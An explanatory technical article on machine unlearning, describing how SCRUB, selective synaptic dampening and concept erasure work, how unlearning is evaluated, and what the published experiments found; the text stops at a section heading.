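# SCRUB, selective synaptic dampening and concept erasure: how they work and how completely they remove knowledge

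## What approximate unlearning tries to achieve and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data or of a chosen concept. Reasons for doing this include deletion requests and the discovery that some training data was mislabeled. Much of the field's early motivation came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on that data too, although *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still debated.

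Most practical unlearning methods are approximate, meaning they edit the existing model without guaranteeing that the result matches a model that never saw the data. SCRUB, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) and concept erasure all work this way.

### Retraining and its cost

Training a neural network spreads the effect of each example over a very large number of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour. Nobody can identify which weights hold a given example, so it can't simply be deleted like a record in a database. The straightforward solution is to remove the unwanted examples (the forget set) from the training data and train a new model (the retrained model) from scratch on the remaining examples (the retain set). The forget set cannot have influenced the retrained model's weights because it wasn't used in training.

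Retraining a large model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Deletion requests can also arrive by the thousand, and even a company that handled them in batches would have to retrain repeatedly.

A scheme called SISA reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. It splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. When a deletion request comes in, only the model for the affected shard needs retraining, and the deleted example has no influence on the new ensemble. But each shard must hold enough data to train a decent model, and a batch of requests scattered over many shards can require as much computation as full retraining. The owner must also have trained the model in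 shards from the start.

Approximate methods start from whatever model exists. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a formal version of their aim. Training involves chance, so training on the retain set produces a distribution of possible models, and so does training on everything followed by unlearning. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. It is approximate, in their definition, if the distance between them is at most some tolerance τ. A common choice of distance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. For every set *S* of possible models it requires

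Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ both at zero the distributions coincide. For deep networks, though, methods that can bound the remaining influence scale badly, so the authors of most approximate methods report experiments in place of a bound.

Hayes and colleagues say such a method should produce a model similar to the retrained one, keep accuracy close to that of the original model, and use fewer resources than retraining. Each goal is easy to achieve by giving up another. Retraining itself fails to save resources, while adding enough random noise to the weights removes every trace of the forget set but also destroys everything else the model learned. The resources that matter include storage as well as running time. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), who introduced SSD in *Fast Machine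 Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, object to methods that require the owner to store the training data permanently or log every update during training.

### Listed examples and open-ended concepts

All of this assumes that someone can list the data in the forget set, but requests often concern something less well defined, such as a fictional character. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, an engineer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrains the model. The new model may still produce images that resemble him, because generative models combine and extend what they have learned. Retraining removes the influence of only the data that someone has identified, and it does not guarantee what the model will output.

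Yoon and colleagues show how easily the scope of a request to forget a concept becomes hard to define. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The training data do not settle such questions, so somebody has to decide. Yoon and colleagues therefore want to reserve "unlearning" for the removal of listed data and use terms such as "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. Common usage is broader, and "concept erasure" here means removing a concept rather than listed examples.

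When the forget set is a list of training examples, the natural reference for testing is a model retrained without them, even if training one is too expensive. A concept usually has no such reference, so RWKU and WMDP, two benchmarks for removing knowledge from language models, score how far the model's answers have changed or worsened.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematical problems. Blocking its answers to those problems would look like success, but the model would still have the general skill it learned from the solutions. By the retraining standard, the model may keep that skill only if it would have learned it from the retain set alone.

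### Why the model should not always fail on forgotten data

A model can correctly classify images it was never trained on, so more errors on the forgotten examples do not necessarily mean better forgetting. In an early experiment, reported in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on faces of ten celebrities. They then chose 100 images from one class as the forget set and retrained without them. The retrained models misclassified only 19.3% of the forgotten photographs and 15.3% of the forgotten faces, because they had seen other images of the same class or person. When the forget set was an entire class, the error rose to 100%, as expected for a classifier trained without any example of that label.

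The correct score thus depends on what the model is supposed to forget. A method that drives accuracy to zero on 100 scattered images has lowered it further than retraining without them would. The same problem arises with language models, where many evaluations use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and treat a lower value as better forgetting. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question scores close to zero but behaves quite unlike a retrained model, which may still give a partly correct answer.

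Overshooting can also do harm. Golatkar and colleagues gave the images to be forgotten random labels and trained the network further. Its predictions on those images then clustered near random guessing, a pattern that neither the original nor the retrained model showed. Anyone looking for deleted images could therefore search for those on which the model's predictions are unusually uncertain. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous.

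However, the owner sometimes wants high error. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, which introduced SCRUB, that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application. If the labels in the forget set reflect a harmful bias, the model should never reproduce them, so the goal is maximal error. If the purpose is privacy, the error should be only as high as the retrained model's.

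### Disputes over the retraining standard

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) doubt that resemblance to a retrained model can define unlearning at all. At each step of training, the algorithm averages the changes called for by a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. Different batches can produce nearly the same average. The owner of a model could therefore go through its training record, replace every batch that contains the deleted example with a near-equivalent that does not, and present the unchanged model as one that never used the example. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

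If training with and without the forget set can produce the same weights, examining the weights cannot show whether unlearning took place. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be defined only for a procedure, and that a claim to have unlearned data needs an outside audit of that procedure.

Later work found the practical threat to be smaller. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated training steps to measure the tiny discrepancies caused by hardware and software. Existing forging methods often left discrepancies several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who recomputed the steps would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work for forging unless someone has engineered the data for that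 purpose. These results make a training record more trustworthy, but similar weights still do not prove unlearning, and the results are of little help to an outsider who has only the finished model.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that a model can differ from a particular retrained model and still be free of the forget set. Retraining on the same retain set with a different learning rate or training procedure yields a different model that is just as free of the deleted data. Their extreme case is a network with random weights, which is useless but contains nothing about the deleted examples, yet would fail a comparison with one particular retrained model. They also prove that two networks can be arbitrarily close in weights and test error while differing sharply in fairness and in resistance to deliberately misleading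 inputs. Hayes and colleagues add that distances between weights are unreliable because rearranging a network's neurons can move its weights a long way without changing its function.

I take these points to count against comparison with *one* retrained model more than against retraining as a reference.

Evaluators can account for variation between retrained models by training several. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that, in image classification, results from a single training run can be unrepresentative even when the architecture and dataset are fixed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses a population of retrained models as its reference. If an unlearned model falls outside the range of that whole population, this is much stronger evidence of leftover influence than a difference from a single retrained model. For cases where retraining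 even one model takes too much compute, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes testing for statistical dependence between the model and the forgotten data instead.

### The kinds of evidence

A proof is the strongest evidence that an unlearning method works, provided its assumptions hold. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as an update rule together with a certificate that the rule works, and argues that experiments alone are not enough for privacy-sensitive uses. But a proof may not apply to deep networks. For example, Golatkar and colleagues derive a perfect update for a quadratic loss function, which deep networks do not have.

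Accuracy on forgotten data is the easiest test to run and the easiest to pass without removing anything. Golatkar and colleagues included a deliberately shallow method that deletes the forgotten class from the network's final layer and leaves all earlier layers unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this network had 100% error on the forgotten class, 0% on the retain set and 21.0% on test images. The retrained model had 100%, 0% and 21.1%, so the two could not be distinguished by accuracy.

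Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. This can work because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. Hayes and colleagues describe the version for unlearning as a game. A coin toss decides whether the observer receives a forgotten example or one that was never in the training data, and the observer, who can query the unlearned model, must guess which. If the best possible observer does no better than chance, the outputs contain no sign that the forgotten examples were trained on. A weak observer's failure is little evidence of this, since a stronger one might succeed. Goel and colleagues also note that the test detects memory of particular examples and can miss broader behavior learned from them.

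Some tests check whether unlearning corrects those bad habits. Goel and colleagues swap the labels of some training images between two classes, train a model on the result, and make the mislabelled images the forget set. If the unlearned model still confuses the two classes on new images, the bad labels are still influencing it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) also applies the idea to poisoned data, which someone has manipulated to corrupt the model. The fault is easy to measure because the experimenter planted it. Success shows that this fault is gone, but other effects of the same data may remain.

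A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to see what information they still hold. It can find knowledge that never reaches the output. A successful probe does not by itself prove that unlearning failed, since a network may separate images of a class it never saw by using features learned from other classes. The useful comparison is again with a probe of the retrained model, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trains such a model for each of its scenarios when it examines SCRUB and other methods. If a probe fails, another type of classifier might still find the information.

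A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned model further and measures how quickly the removed knowledge returns. It requires access to the weights, whereas accuracy and membership inference tests need only the model's outputs. In experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, some methods produced suitable errors on a forgotten class, but the networks relearned it very quickly, a sign that the information was still in the weights. Relearning speed is hard to compare across methods because, as Goel and colleagues point out, it depends on the learning rate and on the loss at which the experimenter stops timing.

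### Three meanings of "scrubbing"

The literature uses "scrub" for three different operations. Golatkar and colleagues "scrub" a network by adding noise to its weights, with more noise in weights that matter less for performance on the retain set. Their main version is called Fisher forgetting. SCRUB, short for "SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound", trains a copy of the model, without adding noise, to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. "Concept scrubbing", from *LEACE* (2023), edits the activations at every layer of a language model, without changing its weights, so that no linear classifier can recover the chosen concept from those activations.

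## How SCRUB works and what its authors measured

SCRUB freezes the original model and trains a copy that starts with the same weights. Kurmanji and colleagues call the original the teacher and the copy the student, terms taken from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another.

### Measuring how far apart two outputs are

A classifier's output for an image is a list of probabilities, one for each class. SCRUB compares the teacher's list *p* with the student's list *q* using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

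KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the classes. The divergence is zero only if the two lists are identical. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the student moves on to 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence rises to about 3.8 nats. It has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the student's probability for the teacher's preferred class approaches zero.

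The formula doesn't include the image's label, so raising the divergence moves the student away from whatever the teacher predicted. For images the teacher trained on, that prediction nearly always matches the label.

### The objective

Kurmanji and colleagues began with the simplest idea, maximizing the average divergence between teacher and student on the forget set. This raised the error on the forget set but also damaged performance on the retain set, because the student uses the same weights for both.

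They therefore added the average of *d* over the retain set as a quantity to keep small. The student now has to stay close to the teacher on retained examples while it moves away on forgotten ones. The last addition is the ordinary task loss on the retain set, which for a classifier is the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. In full, SCRUB minimises

α · mean of *d* over the retain set + γ · mean task loss over the retain set − mean of *d* over the forget set.

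The weights α and γ set the strength of the two retain-set terms relative to the push away from the teacher. SCRUB averages each term over its own set, so a small forget set counts for as much as a large retain set. With 100 images to forget, 39,900 to keep and α equal to one, each forgotten image has 399 times the weight of a retained one in the divergence terms.

The two retain-set terms overlap but are not redundant. Matching the teacher preserves all the probabilities it assigns, including those for wrong classes, while the task loss depends only on the correct label. When Kurmanji and colleagues left out the task loss, performance was slightly but consistently worse, although the error on the forget set was sometimes higher.

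### Why training alternates

Minimising the whole expression at once made the loss oscillate. If the forget set holds 100 dog photographs and the retain set holds thousands of other photographs, an update that stops the student from answering "dog" on the forget set also changes its answers on the retain set. The next update repairs the retain set answers but brings back some of the forgotten ones. The divergence on the forget set can always grow, so the objective has no natural stopping point for forgetting.

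Kurmanji and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other and practitioners often update one several times before updating the other. SCRUB likewise alternates, making one full pass, or epoch, over the forget set to increase the divergence, then one over the retain set to reduce the other two terms. After several rounds, it trains only on the retain set for further epochs to repair any remaining damage. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) expresses the same schedule as a single loss whose form depends on the epoch number.

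To forget 100 images from CIFAR-10, Kurmanji and colleagues used five epochs on the forget set, in batches of 16 images, and five on the retain set, in batches of 64. Each forget epoch therefore made 7 updates and each retain epoch about 624. They used the batch sizes to control the balance between the two. They also cut the learning rate (the size of each update) tenfold partway through, which they describe as crucial for controlling the oscillation.

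They tested the schedule by removing parts of it. Training on the forget set alone raised the retain and validation errors. Too few epochs on the forget set let the forgotten answers return, and without the final retain-only epochs the student never reached a good balance. But six of the twelve published configurations have equal numbers of forget and retain epochs, which, according to the paper's pseudocode, leaves no retain-only epochs at the end.

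### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

For privacy, the model's error on forgotten examples should match that of a model retrained without them, but plain SCRUB tends to raise the error above that level. Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, so Kurmanji and colleagues estimate the target error from held-out data in a version of the method called SCRUB+R.

The owner first sets aside examples that the model never trained on and that are of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set contains only dogs, the held-out set must too. SCRUB then runs as usual and saves a checkpoint after every epoch. At the end, the owner measures the final student's error on the held-out examples and goes back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to it. For instance, if the final student misclassifies 30% of the held-out dogs and 70% of the dogs in the forget set, the owner looks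 for a checkpoint that misclassified about 30% of the dogs in the forget set.

The reasoning is that the student can only get a held-out example right by generalising from other data. After SCRUB has removed as much of the forget set as it can, the held-out error should therefore be close to the error of a model that never saw the forget set. Hayes and colleagues count this stopping rule among SCRUB's important contributions.

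The estimate depends on the held-out data resembling the forget set and on the final student still generalising normally. Similar data is easy to find for a class of photographs but could be hard to find for one person's unusual medical records. If unlearning has damaged the student's recognition of dogs in general, both the held-out error and the target will be too high.

Rewinding can undo excessive forgetting, but if the error on the forget set is still too low at the end of training, no earlier checkpoint is likely to help. Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge this failure and attribute it to their tuning, which protects the retain set and can stop the process too soon.

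### The 2023 experiments

Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN. They used two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, which contains faces of ten celebrities. In the main experiments, they ran each test with three random seeds.

The forget sets were small. In the large-scale tests, they contained either every training image of one class (10% of the data) or 100 images from that class, which is 0.25% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 2% of the Lacuna-10 ones. The small-scale tests used CIFAR-5 and Lacuna-5, which have five classes with 100 training images each. Except in the confusion tests, the small-scale forget set was 25 images from one class, so each image changes the error on that set by four percentage points.

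Among the methods they compared with SCRUB, NegGrad+ is the closest in form. It minimises

β · mean task loss over the retain set − (1 − β) · mean task loss over the forget set.

Setting β to one gives fine-tuning, which is further training on the retain set, and setting it to zero gives pure gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues used 0.95 in small tests and 0.9999 in large ones, because training became unstable at low values. Unlike SCRUB, NegGrad+ has no teacher and trains the model away from the forget set's labels.

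Bad-T, a method by Chundawat and colleagues, trains the student to imitate the original model on the retain set and a "bad" teacher with random weights on the forget set. The formulas in *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) show that Bad-T minimises a divergence on both sets, so the student has a definite target for forgotten examples, whereas SCRUB only pushes the student away from its teacher on those examples. Kurmanji and colleagues had to write their own version of Bad-T because no code was available, so their implementation may partly explain its weak results.

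SCRUB was 5 to 8 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10 but only 2 to 3 times faster on Lacuna-10. Bad-T was 16 to 20 times faster than retraining on both. These ratios compare single runs and exclude the time spent searching for good settings.

### Removing bias

When the model had to forget a whole class, the target was 100% error on the forget set. SCRUB reached that target, or came within a rounding error of it, with both networks on both datasets, and its test error stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the retrained model's. NegGrad+ reached forget-set errors of 87% and 91% on CIFAR-10 but only 7% and 15% on the faces.

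Forgetting 100 images from a class was harder. With ResNet on CIFAR-10, the model misclassified 70.3% of them after SCRUB, compared with 29.7% for the retrained model, and SCRUB raised test error by less than one point. With All-CNN on CIFAR-10, the error on the forgotten images was only 29.3%, and on the faces it was 4.7% with ResNet and 1.7% with All-CNN. In the last three cases, NegGrad+ produced more errors on the forget set (45.3%, 13.0% and 8.7%) but reduced test accuracy more than SCRUB did.

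With an error of 4.7%, the model still predicts the unwanted labels for more than 95% of the forgotten faces, which falls far short of the stated aim that it should *never* predict them. The forget sets in these tests were also ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the tests measured how well SCRUB can suppress chosen answers, but not whether it removes a real bias from a model's behaviour on new images.

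### Resolving confusion

The confusion tests, based on the label-swapping test of Goel and colleagues, give clearer evidence because they measure a real fault on new images. On CIFAR-5, Kurmanji and colleagues took half the training images in each of two classes, 50 per class, swapped their labels, and used those 100 images as the forget set. Interclass test error is the share of new images from the two classes that the model assigns to any wrong class. With ResNet, this error was 56.0% for the original model, 24.0% for the retrained model and 19.0% for SCRUB. NegGrad+ and Bad-T both remained above 47%.

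SCRUB's error is lower than the retrained model's because it made fewer mistakes other than swapping the two classes. Kurmanji and colleagues counted the test images that each model swapped between these classes. Out of 200, the original model swapped 92.0 on average, the retrained model 18.3 and SCRUB 19.7, so SCRUB didn't remove more of the confusion than retraining did. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 3.9 points, the difference in error could also be chance. With All-CNN the order reversed, at 26.0% for SCRUB and 19.0% for the retrained model.

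The method also worked with larger forget sets. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 mislabelled images, SCRUB lowered the interclass test error from 31.2% to 15.1% with ResNet and from 30.2% to 15.0% with All-CNN. Both results were within a percentage point of retraining. With All-CNN, however, the SCRUB model misclassified an average of 54 test images from one of the two classes as the other, compared with 24 for the retrained model.

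SCRUB probably succeeds here partly because its two aims conflict less than usual. The teacher's predictions on mislabelled images are wrong, so moving away from them helps the student learn the correct classes from the retain set. Kurmanji and colleagues also put every mislabelled image in the forget set. An owner who has found only some of the bad labels cannot do that.

### Privacy

The same push towards high error can make forgotten images easier to identify. Kurmanji and colleagues tested this with a basic membership attack. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish forgotten images from test images of the same class, using the unlearned model's loss on each image. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

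These results are for ResNet after a request to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images. EU-k, another method in the comparison, keeps the early layers and retrains the final block on the retain set.

| Model | Error on forgotten images | Test error | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 17.4% | 65.3% |
| Retrained | 29.3% | 17.4% | 54.0% |
| SCRUB | 71.7% | 17.0% | 78.0% |
| SCRUB+R | 19.3% | 17.5% | 58.7% |
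| NegGrad+ | 45.3% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
| Bad-T | 34.7% | 23.5% | 59.7% |
| EU-k | 13.7% | 19.8% | 53.0% |

Plain SCRUB left the forgotten images easier to identify than they were with no unlearning. Its error on them was more than twice the retrained model's, so they could be recognized by their unusually high losses. This might be acceptable when removing biased labels, but it is a serious failure for a deletion request.

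Rewinding repaired most of the damage but overcorrected, giving an average error of 19.3% compared with the retrained model's 29.3%. The error also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. EU-k came closer to the retrained model's attack accuracy but had somewhat higher test error.

In most other settings, SCRUB without rewinding did not overshoot, and attack accuracy was close to 50%. (The paper's main table and appendix give different results for All-CNN on CIFAR-10, but every SCRUB score in either is between 49% and 55%.) With All-CNN on Lacuna-10, SCRUB removed too little. After it ran on 100 faces, the model still classified all of them correctly, and attack accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 59.0% for the original model and 52.0% for the retrained one. Rewinding changed nothing because there was no excess error to undo.

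Kurmanji and colleagues also tried a larger network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. With rewinding, attack accuracy fell from 54.5% to 49.5% when the network had to forget 20 images, but rose from 56.0% to 61.0% when it had to forget 10. The standard deviations range from 12 to 20 points, so neither change is good evidence of rewinding's effect.

Rewinding matches the average error, but the error can still be too low on some examples and too high on others. Kurmanji and colleagues also adapted a stronger attack that models each example separately, and report that SCRUB withstood it better than the other methods they tried.

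### Settings, stopping and the lack of a guarantee

Like most approximate methods, SCRUB does not guarantee forgetting, and Kurmanji and colleagues accept that this may make it unsuitable for some uses. The result therefore depends heavily on the settings the model's owner chooses.

SCRUB's authors found that values of α and γ between 0.1 and 3 made little difference to the retain error, and that several combinations produced good forgetting. Later researchers have used values well outside that range. For CIFAR-10, *The Unseen Threat* (2026) sets γ to 0.6 for forgetting individual samples and to 75 for forgetting a class. The learning rate seems to matter more. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) tried five rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 and found that SCRUB's score for unlearning individual samples varied by 0.28. An automatic procedure for choosing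 among the settings and deciding when to stop reduced the variation to 0.04.

Published comparisons can hide this sensitivity. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tunes SCRUB to bring its accuracy close to the retrained model's, and acknowledges that such tuning might be difficult in practice. A model owner who already had a retrained model would not need SCRUB. The 2023 tuning rule was more realistic in this respect because it looked only for high error on the forget set and little loss of accuracy on the retain and validation sets.

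Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make a more basic objection to raising the error on forgotten data. If the forget set *F* is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do about as well on *F* as on test data. They show that the two accuracies differ by at least ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2|*F*|ε²), where |*F*| is the number of examples in *F*. For 100 random images, the chance of a gap of at least 20 percentage points is below 0.1%. Any method that pushes the error on *F* far above the test error is therefore almost certainly moving the model away from the retrained one.

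They also prove, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning. Their main experiments compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either barely changed the model or ruined it.

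Those experiments did not include SCRUB, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say it faces similar difficulties. Its objective also combines a term to reduce on the retained data with a term to increase on the forget set. I think the argument rules out plain SCRUB as a way to imitate retraining on a random forget set, but it is much weaker when the labels are wrong, because a retrained model would also fail to predict many of those labels. Rewinding partly answers the objection by aiming for the error on similar held-out data. It doesn't address their point that different examples seem to be unlearned at different speeds and may each need their own stopping point.

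### Uses beyond image classification

SCRUB needs only a measure of distance between the teacher's and student's outputs, so researchers have adapted it to other kinds of model. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2023) applies it to neural networks that estimate the results of database queries. The right answer to a query that counts deleted rows is zero, so the model should have *low* error on deleted data.

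They kept the KL divergence for networks that estimate how many rows a query will return. They added the squared differences in the curves' centres and widths for networks that represent the data as a mixture of bell curves. They found no way to apply SCRUB to a third type of model, a variational autoencoder that generates artificial rows.

SCRUB performed well in these tests but was not clearly the best method. It was about as accurate as retraining when counting the remaining rows. Its errors when counting deleted rows were small, though larger than those of NegGrad+ and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was also the best at estimating how many rows a query would return, even though it had usually failed to make the model forget the forget set in the image experiments.

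SCRUB suits language models better, because they also output a list of probabilities, one for each possible next word or word fragment. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses SCRUB as a comparison method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) includes it in a study of how forgotten text returns, and *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) includes it in an audit of deletion from language models. *RULER* (2026) applies it to tables of data such as medical records.

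These versions can differ considerably from the original. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the forget term its own weight. For question-and-answer data, the two divergence terms have weights close to one, the same as the task loss. For plain sentences, both weights are 0.0001, so unless the divergences are enormous, the method is little more than ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set.

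## How selective synaptic dampening works and what its authors measured

SCRUB trains for several epochs on the retain set, so the model's owner has to keep that data. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, and shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set.

Foster and colleagues base the method on evidence that large networks memorise individual training examples and that some weights, especially in later layers, become specialised to a few of those examples. Shrinking those weights should remove what the model memorised while preserving its general skills. For example, the model might still detect the shape of a person in a photograph but no longer identify her as Jane Smith.

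### Fisher importance

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight measures how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. Fisher importance is the average squared gradient over a dataset. For weight θᵢ and a dataset *D* containing |*D*| labelled examples, it is

Fᵢ(*D*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ (∂loss(*x*, *y*)/∂θᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the examples. The squaring matters because, by the end of training, the gradients of different examples nearly cancel. If one example has a gradient of +2 and another has −2, their average is zero but their average square is 4. The weight matters to both examples, even though they pull it in opposite directions.

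Under standard assumptions, Fisher importance also approximates the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves away from its trained value. Calculating second derivatives directly takes a lot of computation, but Fisher importance needs only first derivatives, which training software already produces.

These importances are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, whose other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. If each weight θᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss rises by roughly ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ. SSD keeps only the terms in which *i* equals *j*. For a network with 11 million weights, such as ResNet18, the full matrix would have about 120 trillion entries.

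The diagonal approximation can be badly wrong when the effect of changing one weight depends on how another changes. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does no harm, although the diagonal entries predict some. Shrinking both by the same amount does twice the harm the diagonal entries predict.

### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues had already used Fisher importance in their noise-based method, Fisher forgetting. They wanted even someone who inspected the weights to learn nothing about the forget set beyond what could be learned from the retain set. They therefore looked for a change to the weights that minimises the loss on the retain set plus a multiple of the KL divergence between the distribution of the scrubbed weights and the distribution of weights produced without the forget set.

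Fisher importance on the retain set shows where added noise does the least damage. Golatkar and colleagues compare part of their procedure to "optimal brain damage", a 1989 technique that prunes networks by setting unneeded weights to zero.

When Foster and colleagues used Fisher forgetting to remove the class "rocket" from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the network classified only 1.2% of the retained images correctly, close to random guessing, compared with 72.8% for the retrained model. Fisher forgetting also took 28,744 seconds, about 16 times as long as retraining. On three other tasks, it left accuracy on the retained data between 5% and 13%.

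A later audit, *SMI* (2026), also ranked Fisher forgetting low. The audit uses a statistical form of membership inference to estimate how much of the forget set a model has unlearned. For a ResNet18 that had to forget 5% of CIFAR-100, the estimate was 32.5% after Fisher forgetting and 76.3% after SCRUB. A retrained model, which should score 100%, scored 89.8%, so the estimates are imprecise, but the gap between the two methods is large.

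### From pruning to dampening

Foster and colleagues derive SSD from a crude pruning rule that sets a weight to zero if its Fisher importance for the forget set is above zero. The rule would cause forgetting, but it would also destroy the model, because nearly every weight has some importance for the forget set.

They make the rule stricter by comparing the forget set with the retain set. A weight now goes to zero only if its importance for the forget set is more than α times its importance for the retain set, where α is a threshold that the owner chooses. However, this treats a weight just above the threshold in the same way as one far above it. SSD therefore multiplies each selected weight by a factor that gets smaller as the weight becomes more specialised. It also uses the whole training set in place of the retain set. The final rule is:

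- If Fᵢ(forget) > α · Fᵢ(all), multiply θᵢ by min(λ · Fᵢ(all) / Fᵢ(forget), 1).
- Otherwise, leave θᵢ unchanged.

A smaller value of the setting λ shrinks the selected weights more. The cap of 1 prevents the rule from enlarging any weight.

Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1 for ResNet18 on the CIFAR datasets. With these values, if a weight of 0.3 had an importance of 0.05 for the forget set and 0.002 for all the training data, the threshold would be 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. SSD would select the weight and multiply it by 1 × 0.002/0.05 = 0.04, which would leave 0.012. If the importance for the forget set were only 0.01, it would be below the threshold and the weight would stay at 0.3.

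The selection and dampening rules together limit how much of a selected weight remains. Selection requires Fᵢ(all)/Fᵢ(forget) to be less than 1/α, so the multiplier must be less than λ/α. With α = 10 and λ = 1, every selected weight loses more than 90% of its size, while a weight just below the threshold loses nothing. For face recognition, Foster and colleagues used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which leaves less than 0.2% of each selected weight. Dampening is in principle more gradual than pruning, but these settings make the two nearly equivalent. The Fisher approximation describes the effect of small changes, so it is less reliable for changes this large.

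In *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) varied both SSD settings for the "rocket" class. They found that λ had little effect on the results except at zero, where SSD becomes plain pruning and accuracy fell significantly. They suggest that weights set to zero can act like dead neurons. It isn't clear why this should matter so much, since a small positive λ leaves the selected weights almost as close to zero.

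### Why the owner can discard the training data

The importances for the whole training set need computing only once, whereas those for the retain set would need recomputing for every deletion request, because each request changes that set. The owner can store the training-set importances, one number per weight, and delete the data. A later request requires only the stored numbers and the examples to be forgotten, which someone still has to supply.

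Using all the training data makes little difference if the forget set is small. If the forget set is a share *s* of the data, then

Fᵢ(all) = *s* · Fᵢ(forget) + (1 − *s*) · Fᵢ(retain).

A single CIFAR-100 class is 1% of the data, so a threshold of 10 against all the data is equivalent to a threshold of 11 against the retain set. With a forget set of 5%, the equivalent threshold is 19. At 10%, the rule cannot select any weight, because Fᵢ(all) is always at least a tenth of Fᵢ(forget). In general, SSD selects no weights once the forget set reaches 1/α of the data, so larger forget sets need a lower α.

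The stored importances also become outdated as the model changes. Foster and colleagues expect this to happen slowly because each request alters few weights, and argue that the only effect would be to protect some weights that no longer matter. They acknowledge that retain accuracy must fall after enough requests because SSD has no repair step, but they report no experiment with repeated requests. Like SCRUB, SSD has no mathematical guarantee that it has removed anything.

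### Results on ResNet18 and Vision Transformer

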